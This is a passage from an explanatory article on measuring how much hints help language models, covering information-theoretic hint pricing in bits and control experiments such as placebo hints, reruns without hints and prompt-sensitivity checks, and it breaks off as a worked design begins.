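Most Delphi models gained little even from a full solution with only the final answer removed. Under truncation at *H* = 1, those below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% on GSM8K, although often only a single sum was left to do. Some of these failures may be due to format, since the grader counted an answer as wrong if it didn't follow a particular marker. But the models had five worked examples of the format, so their small uplift mostly reflects how little use they could make of the steps.

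Logit mixing avoids this problem because the teacher can lead even a very weak model to the answer. But it can err in the opposite direction, giving a weak model more help than a strong one at the same *H*. When Qwen2.5 models were tested on AIME with a teacher from the same family, smaller models outscored larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The larger models were more confident, with bigger gaps between their logits, so the teacher's logits had less effect on them. At *H* = 1, when the teacher and the tested model favored different tokens, the mixture favored the teacher's token 51% of the time for the 0.5-billion-parameter model but only 37% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match the tested model's largely restored the expected order. The team chose this fix after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

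In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) found that somewhat stronger models also have trouble with this kind of help. They took mathematics problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a stronger model's correct reasoning. They tested ten models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On problems that were this hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2% with the help. On each model's own set of hard problems, solve rates ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%.

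Li and Goyal consider even those figures inflated, because 18.6% of the reasoning excerpts already contained the correct answer. The models often rejected correct reasoning and switched to a wrong approach. Using excerpts from the model whose reasoning the tested model was trained on did not help either. Results on programming tasks were much better, at up to 47.3% on the shared problems, but most of the programming excerpts contained the answer.

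These solve rates are far below the 80% that Zhou and colleagues reached on MATH-Adv. The models and problems differ, but the form of the hints probably also matters. Zhou and colleagues supplied short steps from a finished human solution, whereas Li and Goyal supplied the opening of a model's working, which can be long and include false starts. They placed it where the tested model would treat it as its own thinking. The same percentage of a solution can therefore help much more in one format than in another.

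Researchers can still learn about a model that can't begin a task by giving it a partial solution. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Base models score near zero on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, because they can't reliably operate the tools. The researchers replayed successful repairs by stronger models, running the software's tests after every code change to find the one that made the tests pass. They then gave each base model the record up to just before that change and let it try 16 times to finish the repair.

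The test ranked ten base models in almost the same order as SWE-bench Verified ranked their fully trained versions. The rank correlation was 0.988, which means only one neighbouring pair was out of order. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, correlated at −0.394 with the later results. Ten models is a small sample, and the repairs came from the same benchmark that the test was meant to predict. In a related test with repairs from a different benchmark, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues measured how much probability each base model gave to the decisive change, and the correlation was still 0.964.

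## Hints priced by the information they carry

Two hints of the same length can give very different amounts of help. For the ice cube question, a tester could supply "Deuterium has twice the mass of ordinary hydrogen" or "Deuterium was discovered by Harold Urey in 1931." Both have eight words, but only the first helps. Supplying a fraction of the solution has the same problem, because half of one solution may contain the key idea while half of another contains only the setup. So two sets of hints may each produce an uplift of 20 points while giving quite different amounts of help.

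Some researchers measure a hint's help in bits, the unit of information theory. One measure is how much the hint raises the probability of the right answer. The other is how low a probability the model assigned to the hint before receiving it.

### Bits as a unit of surprise

If a model assigns probability *p* to an outcome, learning that the outcome happened provides −log₂ *p* bits of information, so each halving of *p* adds one bit. The result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, the answer to a four-option question carries 2 if the model assigns each option equal probability, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10.

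Unlike percentages, the bits carried by independent facts can be added together. If two independent facts have probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8, they carry 2 and 3 bits. Together they have a probability of 1/32, so they carry 5 bits.

The number of bits a hint carries depends on how probable the model already considered it. The statement that deuterium is heavy carries only 0.15 bits for a model that gave it a 90% probability, but 3 bits for a model that gave it a one-in-eight chance.

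### How much a hint raises the chance of the right answer

The value of a hint in bits is

log₂ P(answer | question and hint) − log₂ P(answer | question)

The hint is worth 2 bits if it raises the model's probability for "sinks" from 20% to 80%, and −1 bit if it lowers it from 20% to 10%.

The best-known measure of this kind applies to a whole question instead of a hint. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, trained two copies of a model on each dataset. One copy saw the inputs. The other saw blanks, so it could learn only how common each answer was. Their *pointwise V-information* (PVI) for an input *x* with right answer *y* is

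PVI(*x* → *y*) = log₂ *g*′[*x*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[∅](*y*)

where *g*′[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the first copy gives the right answer and *g*[∅](*y*) is the probability that the second copy gives it. The *V* stands for the family of models under test, since the same text can be informative to one model and useless to another. Encrypting a text, for example, leaves all its information in place but makes it unusable to most models.

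One of their items is the sentence "Wash you!", correctly labeled "ungrammatical" in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Its PVI for BERT, a language model from 2018, was −4.6 bits, which means that seeing the sentence made the correct label about 25 times less probable. If the copy trained on blank inputs gave "ungrammatical" a 30% chance, the copy that saw the sentence gave it about 1.2%.

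A low PVI indicates that a question is hard for that model, and a low average indicates that a dataset is hard. On three datasets, BERT started to give wrong answers when PVI fell to roughly 0.5 bits, although the datasets did not all have the same number of labels. But some of the lowest scores came from faulty labels. One dataset, for example, lists "Cynthia chewed." as ungrammatical, which is at least debatable.

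Ethayarajh and colleagues also used a conditional version, which is the closest to a hint test. It measures how many bits one input adds when the model already has another. In a hate-speech dataset, fifty offensive words carried 0.490 bits about the label by themselves and 0.482 bits when the model already had the post's tone (positive or negative). If the model already has a question and the added input is a hint, the measure gives the value of the hint.

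Training two copies of a model for each dataset takes a lot of compute when the model is large. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the two copies with two prompts to one model. Both prompts contained a few example answers, but one left the inputs blank. GPT-3's accuracy was at most 4% on the lowest-scoring fifth of questions and at least 93% on the highest-scoring fifth.

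The scores depended on which examples were in the prompt. The correlation between scores from different sets of examples averaged 0.55 and was below 0.3 in 23% of cases. The average score hardly changed between sets, which is partly why Lu and colleagues call the scores stable. But individual questions can change rank without changing the average, so a single question's score deserves less trust.

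Some recent work still trains models. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, trained pairs of Llama models to measure how much information product listings on Etsy carried about whether an AI agent would select them. The amount rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT.

#### Documents as hints

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, came closer to an ordinary hint test. They gave a small Qwen model 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require facts from two passages, and measured how many bits it took to specify the exact answer:

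| Passages in the prompt | Average bits for the answer | Saving in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | |
| Two irrelevant | 21.5 | 3.0 |
| Two relevant | 6.2 | 18.3 |
| Both kinds, ten in all | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The relevant passages raised the typical probability of the exact answer from about 1 in 23 million to 1 in 72, a gain of about 18 bits. They helped on every question, while the irrelevant passages helped on 76 and hurt on 24. Some of the gain, about a sixth, might therefore come merely from having text of the right general kind in the prompt. Some of the rest probably comes from copying, because HotpotQA answers usually appear word for word in the relevant passages.

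Qin and Zhang point out that measuring a hint's effect in bits can distinguish cases that accuracy can't. A hint that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ provides 90 bits, but a tester who counts right answers will see zero with or without the hint.

A gain in bits still doesn't prove that the hint supplied knowledge. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions. Three small reasoning models became more likely to choose the named option whether or not it was right, so the hint would be worth a positive number of bits whenever it happened to name the right one. For options with starting probabilities between 10% and 90%, the average rise in log-odds was about the same throughout the range, as assumed in the constant-odds formula. Two of the models still moved towards the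 named option when the prompt described its source as having zero accuracy.

Raising the probability of the right answer may not lead a model to reach it. In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) had one model read another's mathematics solutions step by step and tracked the probability the reading model assigned to the true answer. That probability didn't consistently separate solutions that ended correctly from those that didn't.

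### Charging for the hint itself

All these measures treat the hint as free, so a document containing the answer and a single suggestive word both cost nothing. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, instead charge the model for what it learns. They wanted to know how close language models come to producing research ideas from papers published after their training, which is far too rare an event to measure by sampling. Their procedure has four steps:

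1. The model under test, called the generator, asks a multiple-choice question about the unknown idea and assigns a probability to each possible answer.
2. A second model, the guide, has read a summary of the idea and selects an answer. It can't tell the generator anything else.
3. The generator pays −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to the selected answer.
4. The first three steps repeat until the generator submits an idea, which a third model, the judge, compares with the target.

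If the judge accepts an idea only some of the time, that also adds to the generator's bit count. Acceptance in one of three evaluations adds 1.6 bits.

Their example uses ResNet, a design for image-recognition networks in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The generator first outputs a question about the research field and assigns 45% to language processing, 25% to robotics and 30% to computer vision. The guide selects computer vision, which counts as 1.74 bits. After two more answers, the generator submits the right idea, for a total of 7.38 bits. The generator can't lower the total by assigning high probability to every answer, because the probabilities for each question must add up to 1.

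#### Why the cost limits how unlikely success can be

Suppose a guided run uses *K* bits of information. Without the guide, the same generator can draw each answer at random from its own probabilities. The chance that it draws all the answers the guide selected is the product of their probabilities, which is 2⁻ᴷ if the judge always accepts the final idea. The generator has then received the same text as in the guided run, and it will submit the same idea if the random choices in its own reasoning are also the same. It may also reach the idea by other routes, which can only increase its chances, so its probability of success without help is at least 2⁻ᴷ. For the ResNet example, that is about 1 in 167.

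Costs vary between runs, so the full theorem uses averages:

P(unaided success) ≥ average of 2⁻ᴷ ≥ 2^−(average *K*)

If half the runs use 10 bits of hints and half use 20, the first bound is about 1 in 2,000. The second uses the average of 15 bits and gives about 1 in 33,000. Both bounds are valid, but the first is closer to the true probability because the 10-bit runs contribute nearly all of it.

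The same reasoning connects a hint's price to its value. A model that draws its own hints will be right at least as often as it draws this particular hint and then answers correctly:

P(right) ≥ P(hint) × P(right | hint)

Taking logarithms shows that the hint's value in bits can't exceed the information it carries. If the model assigned the fact about deuterium a probability of one in eight and answers correctly 90% of the time once it has the fact, it must be right at least 11% of the time when it has to generate the hint itself. This bound applies only when the model asks and answers its own questions in this way, and it might do better or worse with an ordinary prompt.

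Measuring the log-probability of a text is a special case in which every question is "what is the next token?" But this counts the information in the exact wording as well as in the idea. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 needed a median of 1,147 bits to reproduce the summaries of the target ideas word for word, compared with 102.4 bits to recover their essence.

### Results on 87 papers

Wen and colleagues tested five generators on 87 deep-learning papers that ranked first on Hugging Face's Daily Papers page between May and September 2026. They excluded any paper whose contents one of the models could largely describe from the title alone. The main judge accepted an idea if it matched the paper's central object and defining mechanism, even if the wording differed.

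The target in one walkthrough was SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents, described in a paper from the separate development set. The generator reached the right field after 11.9 bits. By 32.8 bits its idea included a reusable skill library, and by 48.2 bits a shared hub in which a language model checks contributions. After a further hint that the hub had an organised scheme of skills and their relations, the judge accepted the idea at 64.1 bits. The idea still lacked some details of the paper, such as the creation of skills from software repositories.

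| Generator | Bits needed for half the papers | Bits needed for 80% of the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 69.9 | 104.3 |
| Opus 5 | 70.4 | 141.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 | 111.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 102.4 | Not reached |

The first three are nearly tied at the median but differ on harder papers. Fable 5.1's median corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10²¹, so no realistic number of unaided attempts would have shown a difference between it and GLM 5.3. The gap between the two is 32.5 bits, a factor of about six billion.

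An ensemble that picks one of the first three models at random had a median of only 55.8 bits. Its bit count on any paper is at most 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) above the lowest of the three models' counts, and different models had the lowest count on different papers. Some of the improvement comes from having more attempts. On the development set, combining two runs of Opus 5 lowered the median from 72.4 to 70.2 bits. The ensemble's improvement was much larger, at 14 bits, so most of it probably comes from differences between the models.

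#### What else affects the cost

The result depends heavily on how strict the judge is. GLM 5.3's median fell from 102.4 bits to 59.9 bits when a more lenient judge required only the same research direction and type of contribution.

The software around the generator, which suggests kinds of question and manages its memory, also affects the results. On the 40 development papers, letting GPT-6 Astra submit eight candidate ideas instead of one cut its median from 63.7 to 53.1 bits under the lenient judge. The same change made almost no difference under the strict judge, but a better way of summarising earlier work cut that median from 74.9 to 68.1 bits. Both reductions are larger than the differences between the three leading models in the table, so different software could easily change the models' order.

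Changing the guide from Fable 5 to Opus 5 had almost no effect (45.0 and 44.9 bits). Repeating the whole test also made little difference (45.0 and 46.4 bits), although the number of bits needed for individual papers varied considerably. More reasoning didn't always help. Opus 5 needed a median of 54.6 bits at its maximum setting, against 45.0 at the setting below, though it succeeded on one more paper at the maximum. Spending limits of $50 for the generator and $15 each for the guide and judge also affected the results, since GLM 5.3 succeeded on fewer than 80% of papers within the guide's budget.

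GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share a base model and differ only in later training, yet the median fell from 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 bits for GLM 5.3. Later training can add facts, but it seems more likely that GLM 5.3 made better use of knowledge already in the base model, or became better at asking questions and assigning probabilities.

### Why a high cost doesn't mean a lack of good ideas

A figure of 70 bits is the amount of information a model needs to reach one particular idea. A model that picks at random from a trillion excellent ideas would still need about 40 bits to reach any given one. Wen and colleagues compare this with writing, where a model can produce good text even though it would need thousands of bits to produce any specific passage.

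The breakdown for Opus 5 supports this. Its successful runs used 72 bits of hints on average, 15 of them to identify the field and the type of contribution. The software gave all the options equal probability at that stage, so those 15 bits don't measure the model's ability. Another 44 bits went to finding missing keywords, and nearly half of those came from selections in which the guide had to confirm a phrase's first letters. Much of the information therefore went to identifying the authors' idea, and some of it went to spelling.

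The measured amount of hint information is also only an upper limit. A better guide or better questions might lead the model to the same idea with less information, so a high figure doesn't prove that the unaided probability is low. Even when the figure is low, the model may not be able to tell that the idea would work, because the test never asks it to choose between good and bad ideas.

### Bits compared with relative error reduction

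Bits and relative error reduction can rank the same hints in opposite orders:

| Chance of a right answer | Gain in bits | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% → 3.2% | 5.0 | 3% |
| 20% → 80% | 2.0 | 75% |
| 90% → 99% | 0.14 | 90% |

A gain in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probability of success with the hint and the baseline probability. It therefore makes improvements on hard questions look largest, as does dividing a gain by baseline accuracy. Bits are most useful where success is very rare, and relative error reduction is more useful where a model is already right most of the time.

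Measuring in bits also penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a hint raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 90% on one question and lowers it from 50% to 10% on another. Expected accuracy stays at 50%, so the relative error reduction is zero, but the average change is −0.74 bits. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) uses these probabilities to prove that a model can become more certain on every question while the average log-probability of the right answer falls.

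The main advantage of counting the bits in each hint is that the tester no longer has to make hints equally helpful. A revealing answer counts as more bits than a vague one if the model found it less likely, and a hint that gives away the whole solution counts as roughly as many bits as the solution. The record also shows which pieces of information took the most bits. In Wen and colleagues' test, the number of bits for an idea had almost no correlation with the length of its summary or of the paper, so the bit count was not just a measure of length.

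These numbers are hard to obtain, though. If the model doesn't reason first, reading off the probability of a short answer takes little compute, but many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. If the model does reason first, the tester has to estimate the probability by sampling. For two of their models, Guo and colleagues sampled 500 answers to each of 800 pairs of question and suggested option, under four prompts, for a total of 1.6 million answers per model. Priced Guidance avoids both problems by having the generator write out its own probabilities, but it needs a guide, a judge and a long conversation for each target.

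Comparisons between results are not always fair, even when both are in bits. Frey and Ethayarajh compare models on the same data, or datasets with the same model. Qin and Zhang ask anyone comparing different tasks to report the data, the standard for a correct answer and the computing budget along with the bits. For example, the 18 bits that relevant passages saved on HotpotQA measure how much they helped a tiny model, with nothing deducted for the information they supplied, whereas the 70 bits for a research idea given to Fable 5.1, a leading model, are the amount counted against the model for using the hint.

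## Control experiments: knowledge or a changed prompt

In Qin and Zhang's test on HotpotQA, even irrelevant passages moved the model a little towards the right answer. At least five things besides new knowledge can produce an uplift, and testers have a control for each:

| Possible cause of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| A second chance: the model would have got some questions right on another try anyway | Ask again without the hint |
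| A longer prompt | Add unrelated text of the same length |
| A cue to reason, or to give the answer in the right format | Use the same instructions with and without the hint, and count unreadable answers |
| A clearer question | Clarify the question without adding facts, then test the hint on the clarified version |
| A narrower topic | Add true facts from the same topic that don't help with the question |

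### A second chance

Testers often collect the questions a model got wrong, add hints and ask again. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 questions, and solves about 50. If the tester reruns the 50 failures without a hint, the model solves about 25 of them. If the tester had added a hint to the second run, they would have credited it with halving the error rate. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A group chosen for bad results tends to do better next time because some of those results were due to bad luck.

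Baseline accuracy alone doesn't determine how large the effect will be. A model that always solves 50 of the questions and never solves the other 50 also scores 50%, but a rerun fixes none of its failures. Making the model deterministic, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer, doesn't help much. Adding any text changes the prompt, which can change the answer when the model was close to choosing a different one.

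The control is to ask the failed questions again without the hint and subtract the number the model now gets right from the number it gets right with the hint. For the overall score, it's enough to run every question with and without the hint, because answers that change from right to wrong by chance then offset those that change from wrong to right.

*More Yap Less Meaning* tested eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic and logic questions, and retried only the questions each model got wrong. For each one, the model saw its own reasoning and the right answer, wrote itself a hint that left the answer out, and tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. The main results include no retry without hints, and accuracy could not have fallen, because the models never retried questions they had got right. If a model started at 70% accuracy and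 corrected 15% of its wrong answers by chance, its accuracy would rise by 4.5 points. This doesn't undermine the paper's conclusion that small models gain little from their own hints, because the true gain may be even smaller.

### Missing facts and wavering answers

Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2026), in *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, did subtract the effect of a second chance. They had GPT-5 write thousands of short instructions, each usually covering about three similar exam questions. Each instruction contained background knowledge, a procedure for that kind of question, and common mistakes. A small model then received the five instructions closest to each new question. This raised the average accuracy of five small models from 64.3% to 74.9% on MedQA, a set of medical board-exam questions, from 50.9% to 54.2% on law questions, and from 84.1% to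 86.5% on mathematics word problems.

To find out which errors the instructions were fixing, Alkiek and colleagues asked four of the models each question five times. They called a question "usually right" if three or four answers were correct, "rarely right" if one or two were, and "always wrong" if none was. They then tried six interventions. Two added no information, either switching on the model's thinking mode or taking a majority vote over three answers. Three others each added one part of the instruction, and the last added all of it. They counted a question as fixed only if three new answers were all correct.

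Requiring three correct answers already removes most lucky successes on always-wrong questions. A model with a 20% chance of solving a question will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, but it has less than a 1% chance of then succeeding three times in a row. The rule is much less effective for usually-right questions, since a model with an 80% chance will pass about half the time. Alkiek and colleagues therefore also subtracted the share of questions that the model got right in three new attempts with nothing added to the prompt.

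After that subtraction, background knowledge alone fixed 20% of the always-wrong questions on MedQA, while thinking and voting each fixed less than 7% on all three exams. The table gives the MedQA results before the subtraction, averaged here over the four models:

| Intervention | Usually right | Rarely right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | 59% | 26% | 8% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 30% | 6% |
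| Background knowledge | 65% | 44% | 21% |
| Procedure | 53% | 30% | 9% |
| Common mistakes | 54% | 31% | 16% |
| Full instruction | 67% | 45% | 24% |

(Voting may look too good on the usually-right questions, because two correct answers out of three are enough to win a vote.)

Alkiek and colleagues conclude that only background knowledge helps with the always-wrong questions. That is too strong, since the common-mistakes part of the instruction fixed 16% of them. The one instruction they print in full may explain why. It accompanies an exam question about what to do next for a patient who appears to have toxic megacolon, a dangerous swelling of the bowel. The right answer is an abdominal x-ray. The background knowledge gives a plain x-ray as the first-line test, the procedure begins by ordering one, and the common mistakes include a reminder to choose one first. All three parts contain the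 deciding fact, so the experiment can't really separate facts from procedures. It does show that stating the fact can help where further thought does not, though about three quarters of the always-wrong questions stayed wrong even with the full instruction.

Voting is also a useful baseline for the overall scores. On MedQA, it added 2.4 points, far less than the 10.6 from instructions. On the mathematics problems, it added 3.3 points, more than the 2.4 from instructions. Since extra attempts can match the instructions' gain in mathematics, that gain is poor evidence that the models lacked mathematical knowledge.

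### Placebo hints

A placebo hint resembles a real one but lacks the relevant knowledge. When Alkiek and colleagues gave the models five instructions drawn at random from the same collection, average accuracy fell by 2.0 points on MedQA, 2.0 on law and 0.7 on mathematics. So the gains did not come from the extra length or the instructions' format. KRUX's lists of a model's own ingredients and the false product-cost document served a similar purpose.

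Random instructions are usually about a different topic, though, so comparing them with the real ones can't show whether the real ones helped by narrowing the topic. Another part of the study suggests that topic matters. When Alkiek and colleagues withheld the MedQA questions and showed the models only the answer options, the models picked the right one 22.7% of the time. Adding five textbook passages on the hidden question's topic, none written with the exam in mind, raised this to 39.8%.

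The same study also contains a comparison that comes close to an on-topic placebo. GPT-5 read the five passages and the five instructions for every MedQA question and judged whether each set contained the deciding fact. For questions that the small models had got wrong unaided, the average shares that came right were:

| Where the deciding fact was | Right with passages | Right with instructions |
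|---|---|---|
| In both | 58% | 65% |
| Only in the instructions | 23% | 60% |
| Only in the passages | 44% | 30% |
| In neither | 22% | 22% |

Text that contained the fact fixed 44% to 65% of the errors, while on-topic text without it fixed 22% to 30%. The lower range estimates the combined effect of luck, length and topic. The two middle rows are the most convincing because each compares two texts on the same questions, and the text with the fact did better in both. GPT-5 had seen the correct answers and written the instructions itself, so its judgments may be biased, but it is hard to see how that bias would make passages beat instructions in the third row.

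Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, chose their placebos according to what the model had already used. Four strong models listed the facts that lead to the right answer for questions from MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. An evaluator model then checked which of these facts appeared in the reasoning of Llama3-8B-Instruct, and whether Llama had applied them correctly. Llama retried the questions it had got wrong with one of four additions:

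- a randomly chosen fact
- a fact it had already used correctly
- a fact it had misapplied
- all the facts it had misapplied or left out

A fact that Llama had already used correctly is a clever control because it is true, on topic and looks just like a real hint, but Llama has shown that it doesn't need it. Supplying the missing facts raised accuracy considerably when Llama had only left facts out. When it had misapplied some facts, supplying everything it had misapplied or omitted brought accuracy on the questions it had got wrong to 66.2%. A model that switched at random to one of the other three options would get 33% of them right.

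The comparison isn't quite even, because the last addition can contain many facts and the placebos only one. Some of the "facts" are also closer to steps in a solution. For a question about how fast the water level falls in a leaking cone, the list includes the rule to use and the equation linking volume to height, which is most of the plan. It also includes a formula that is wrong for this problem because it treats the radius of the water's surface as fixed while the level drops. Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o check about 4,000 of their facts by web search, and it accepted 94.1%.

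### When a wrong fact works as well

A placebo can also contain a falsehood. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, compared true and false facts and found no clear difference. This was not an ordinary hint experiment, because they put the fact into the model's own answer and left the prompt alone:

1. Three models answered 200 short questions about obscure facts. Sadi and colleagues kept 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built at least one further claim on it.
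2. They cut each answer off at the first wrong fact and put the correct fact in its place.
3. They presented this to the model as the beginning of its own reply and let it continue.
4. They repeated the procedure with a different wrong fact in the same place.

The experiment measured errors in the rest of the answer rather than accuracy, which would have been meaningless because the inserted fact was the answer. Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, counted the later claims that the reference contradicted or failed to support. The share of answers with at least one such claim fell from 92.5% to 48.1% when the models continued from the correct fact.

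The different wrong fact worked about as well as the correct one, so the improvement isn't strong evidence that the truth put the models back on track. In the 97 cases where the model continued both versions, the rest of the answer was free of errors 54.6% of the time after the correct fact and 60.8% after the wrong one. A gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The models also seem not to have known the truth in the first place, as they got only 2 of the 111 questions right when asked again from scratch.

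Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations. Replacing the original fact may break a chain of claims that depended on it, whatever the replacement is. Or the later claims may have been separate inventions that the model happens to make less often after a different opening. The second explanation resembles regression to the mean, because they had selected answers that made further claims after an error, and nearly all those answers had later errors, so almost any change could have helped a lot. The experiment shows how impressive an uncontrolled result can look, but it doesn't show that false hints generally work as well as true ones.

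### Length and harmful placebos

Any hint makes the prompt longer, so the effect of length is easy to confuse with the effect of content. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a random-text control for studies of how worked examples in the prompt change a model's internal activity. Without one, researchers can't tell whether the examples' content or their length caused the change. The control requires one more run through the model per example, and the same argument applies to hints.

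In *More Yap Less Meaning*, longer hints went with smaller gains, but the long hints were also worse, with repeated fragments, stray formatting instructions and invented continuations of the problem. Harder questions might also lead to longer hints, so the researchers compared 100 examples of similar difficulty by hand. The long hints were still mostly noisy and unsuccessful, which suggests that length was a sign of a confused hint. Testing the effect of length itself would have required padding good short hints with neutral text.

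The content of the hints in that study could still have mattered, even though useful and useless hints covered nearly the same topics. For example, "multiply before you add" and "add before you multiply" contain the same words, but only one of them may be right.

A placebo can itself lower a model's score. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) tested whether a model does better when it sees earlier attempts at a problem. The placebo was a set of solutions to unrelated problems, similar in total length to the genuine attempts. It lowered accuracy by 16.4 points compared with solving the problem afresh. Accuracy with the genuine attempts was 4.5 points higher than with the placebo, a difference small enough to be chance, but still about 12 points lower than with a fresh solution. A tester who compared the genuine attempts only with the placebo would have reported a gain, even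 though accuracy was higher without them.

More than half of the wrong answers in the placebo runs matched an answer from one of the unrelated solutions, so a placebo should not contain anything the model could mistake for an answer. The placebo's topic also matters. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) placed distracting passages alongside the one that held the answer. With 50-word passages, a Qwen model's rate of exact answers was 4.5 points higher when the distractors were far from the question's subject than when they were close to it. With 80-word passages, the advantage disappeared. The placebo effect to subtract therefore varies with length and topic, so the placebo should match the real hint in both.

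### Clearer questions

A hint can also help by clarifying what the question is asking. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) had a language model rewrite questions to make them less ambiguous, using background text from which another model had removed the answer. They gave the tested models the rewritten questions without the background text. On a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the accuracy of GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, from 13.9% to 37.2%. That is a relative error reduction of 27%, larger than most of the gains from knowledge ingredients in KRUX.

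The rewriting model had also seen the correct answer, so the result doesn't establish that unclear wording caused more than a quarter of the errors. In one published example, the original question is what kind of lasers zinc sulfide crystals are used in, and the rewritten question is which part of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. The background text mentions the crystals' use in lasers but not the spectrum, so the rewriting model most likely got that idea from the answer. The new question is clearer, but it also rules out reasonable answers to the original, such as "solid-state lasers".

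As a precaution, Majurski and Matuszek had a judge model compare each rewritten question with the original, and they discarded those that differed too much or revealed more of the answer. But knowing what type of answer to give is useful even when the question doesn't reveal the answer.

They also compared rewriting with placing the background text before the original question. Averaged over all models and datasets, accuracy on the rewritten questions was 13.0 points higher than on the originals and 13.5 points higher than on the originals with background text, so the text alone made almost no difference. They describe the comparison as fair because both methods use the same information, but only the rewriting model had the answer. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, rewriting had no consistent advantage over the background text, so the large gain for GPT-5-mini isn't evidence that rewriting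 works better there.

In a further test, the model taking the exam rewrote each question itself before answering, and the gain disappeared. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting has to be a separate step. A simpler explanation is that the model taking the exam presumably couldn't see the answers. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating the original experiment with a rewriter that can't see the answers. In hint tests, too, whoever clarifies the questions should not know the answers.

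### How much the prompt alone can change a score

Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, gave models that can process images a set of tests designed for children aged 5 to 12. Before the main study they tried many prompts, which varied the layout, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model that it was an expert. Some also included general advice, such as to beware of tempting wrong options. These are some of the larger differences:

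| Test | Model | Worst prompt | Plain prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Qwen 0.8B | 48.2% | 71.8% | 84.1% |
| Mathematics | Qwen 0.8B | 27.9% | 29.6% | 57.0% |
| Sentence understanding | Qwen 2B | 43.4% | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| Picture patterns | InternVL 2B | 17.7% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Picture patterns | InternVL 8B | 44.3% | 44.3% | 57.0% |

Compared with the plain prompt, the best prompt cut Qwen 0.8B's errors by 44% on vocabulary and 39% on mathematics. No model in KRUX gained that much from DeepSeek-R1's facts. The comparison is a little unfair, because Tan and colleagues picked the best of many prompts after seeing the results, so some of that advantage will be luck. On a mental rotation test, another small model scored 48.2% with the plain prompt and 62.7% with the best method, but the difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for the model's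 preference for certain answer positions.

The same prompt change could help on one test and hurt on another. Asking Qwen 0.8B to reason step by step produced its best score in mathematics and its worst in vocabulary, partly because small models often used up their word limit before giving a readable answer. Telling InternVL 2B that it was an expert lowered its score on picture patterns by 20.3 points, while a prompt with the same message gave InternVL 8B its best score. So a hint that happens to make a model reason more could produce a large uplift, or a large loss, without supplying any knowledge. A difference in uplift between two model sizes could have the same cause.

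Not all of this variation reflects what the models can do. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) collected 11,469 questions with nine rewordings of each. When they asked Llama 3.1 in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, it correctly answered Khartoum. When they asked at which geographical location the rivers meet, it answered "Sudan's confluence", which they counted as wrong. That answer is unhelpful, but the reworded question no longer asks for a city.

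Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods like this one. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the variation came from graders that accept only certain wordings, or from scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers rather than by its written answer. They conclude that modern models are more robust to different prompts than most researchers had believed. The matter isn't settled. The full title of *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) attributes the rankings on modern leaderboards to "config-fragile items".

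A rigid grader is a problem for a hint test even if the model is perfectly stable. A hint that mentions the capital of Sudan might change "Sudan's confluence" to "Khartoum" for a model that knew the city all along, and the grader would count this as a gain. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but a model's answers can change with the order of the options. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, reversed the order of the options on MMLU and found that GPT-3.5 changed 31% of its answers. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but they also found that the larger models changed their answers more often on harder subjects. Testers are most likely to try hints on those subjects, so a second chance will fix the most errors there.

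### A worked design

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model lacks the facts for 400 multiple-choice science questions. A design that covers all five rival explanations could look like this:

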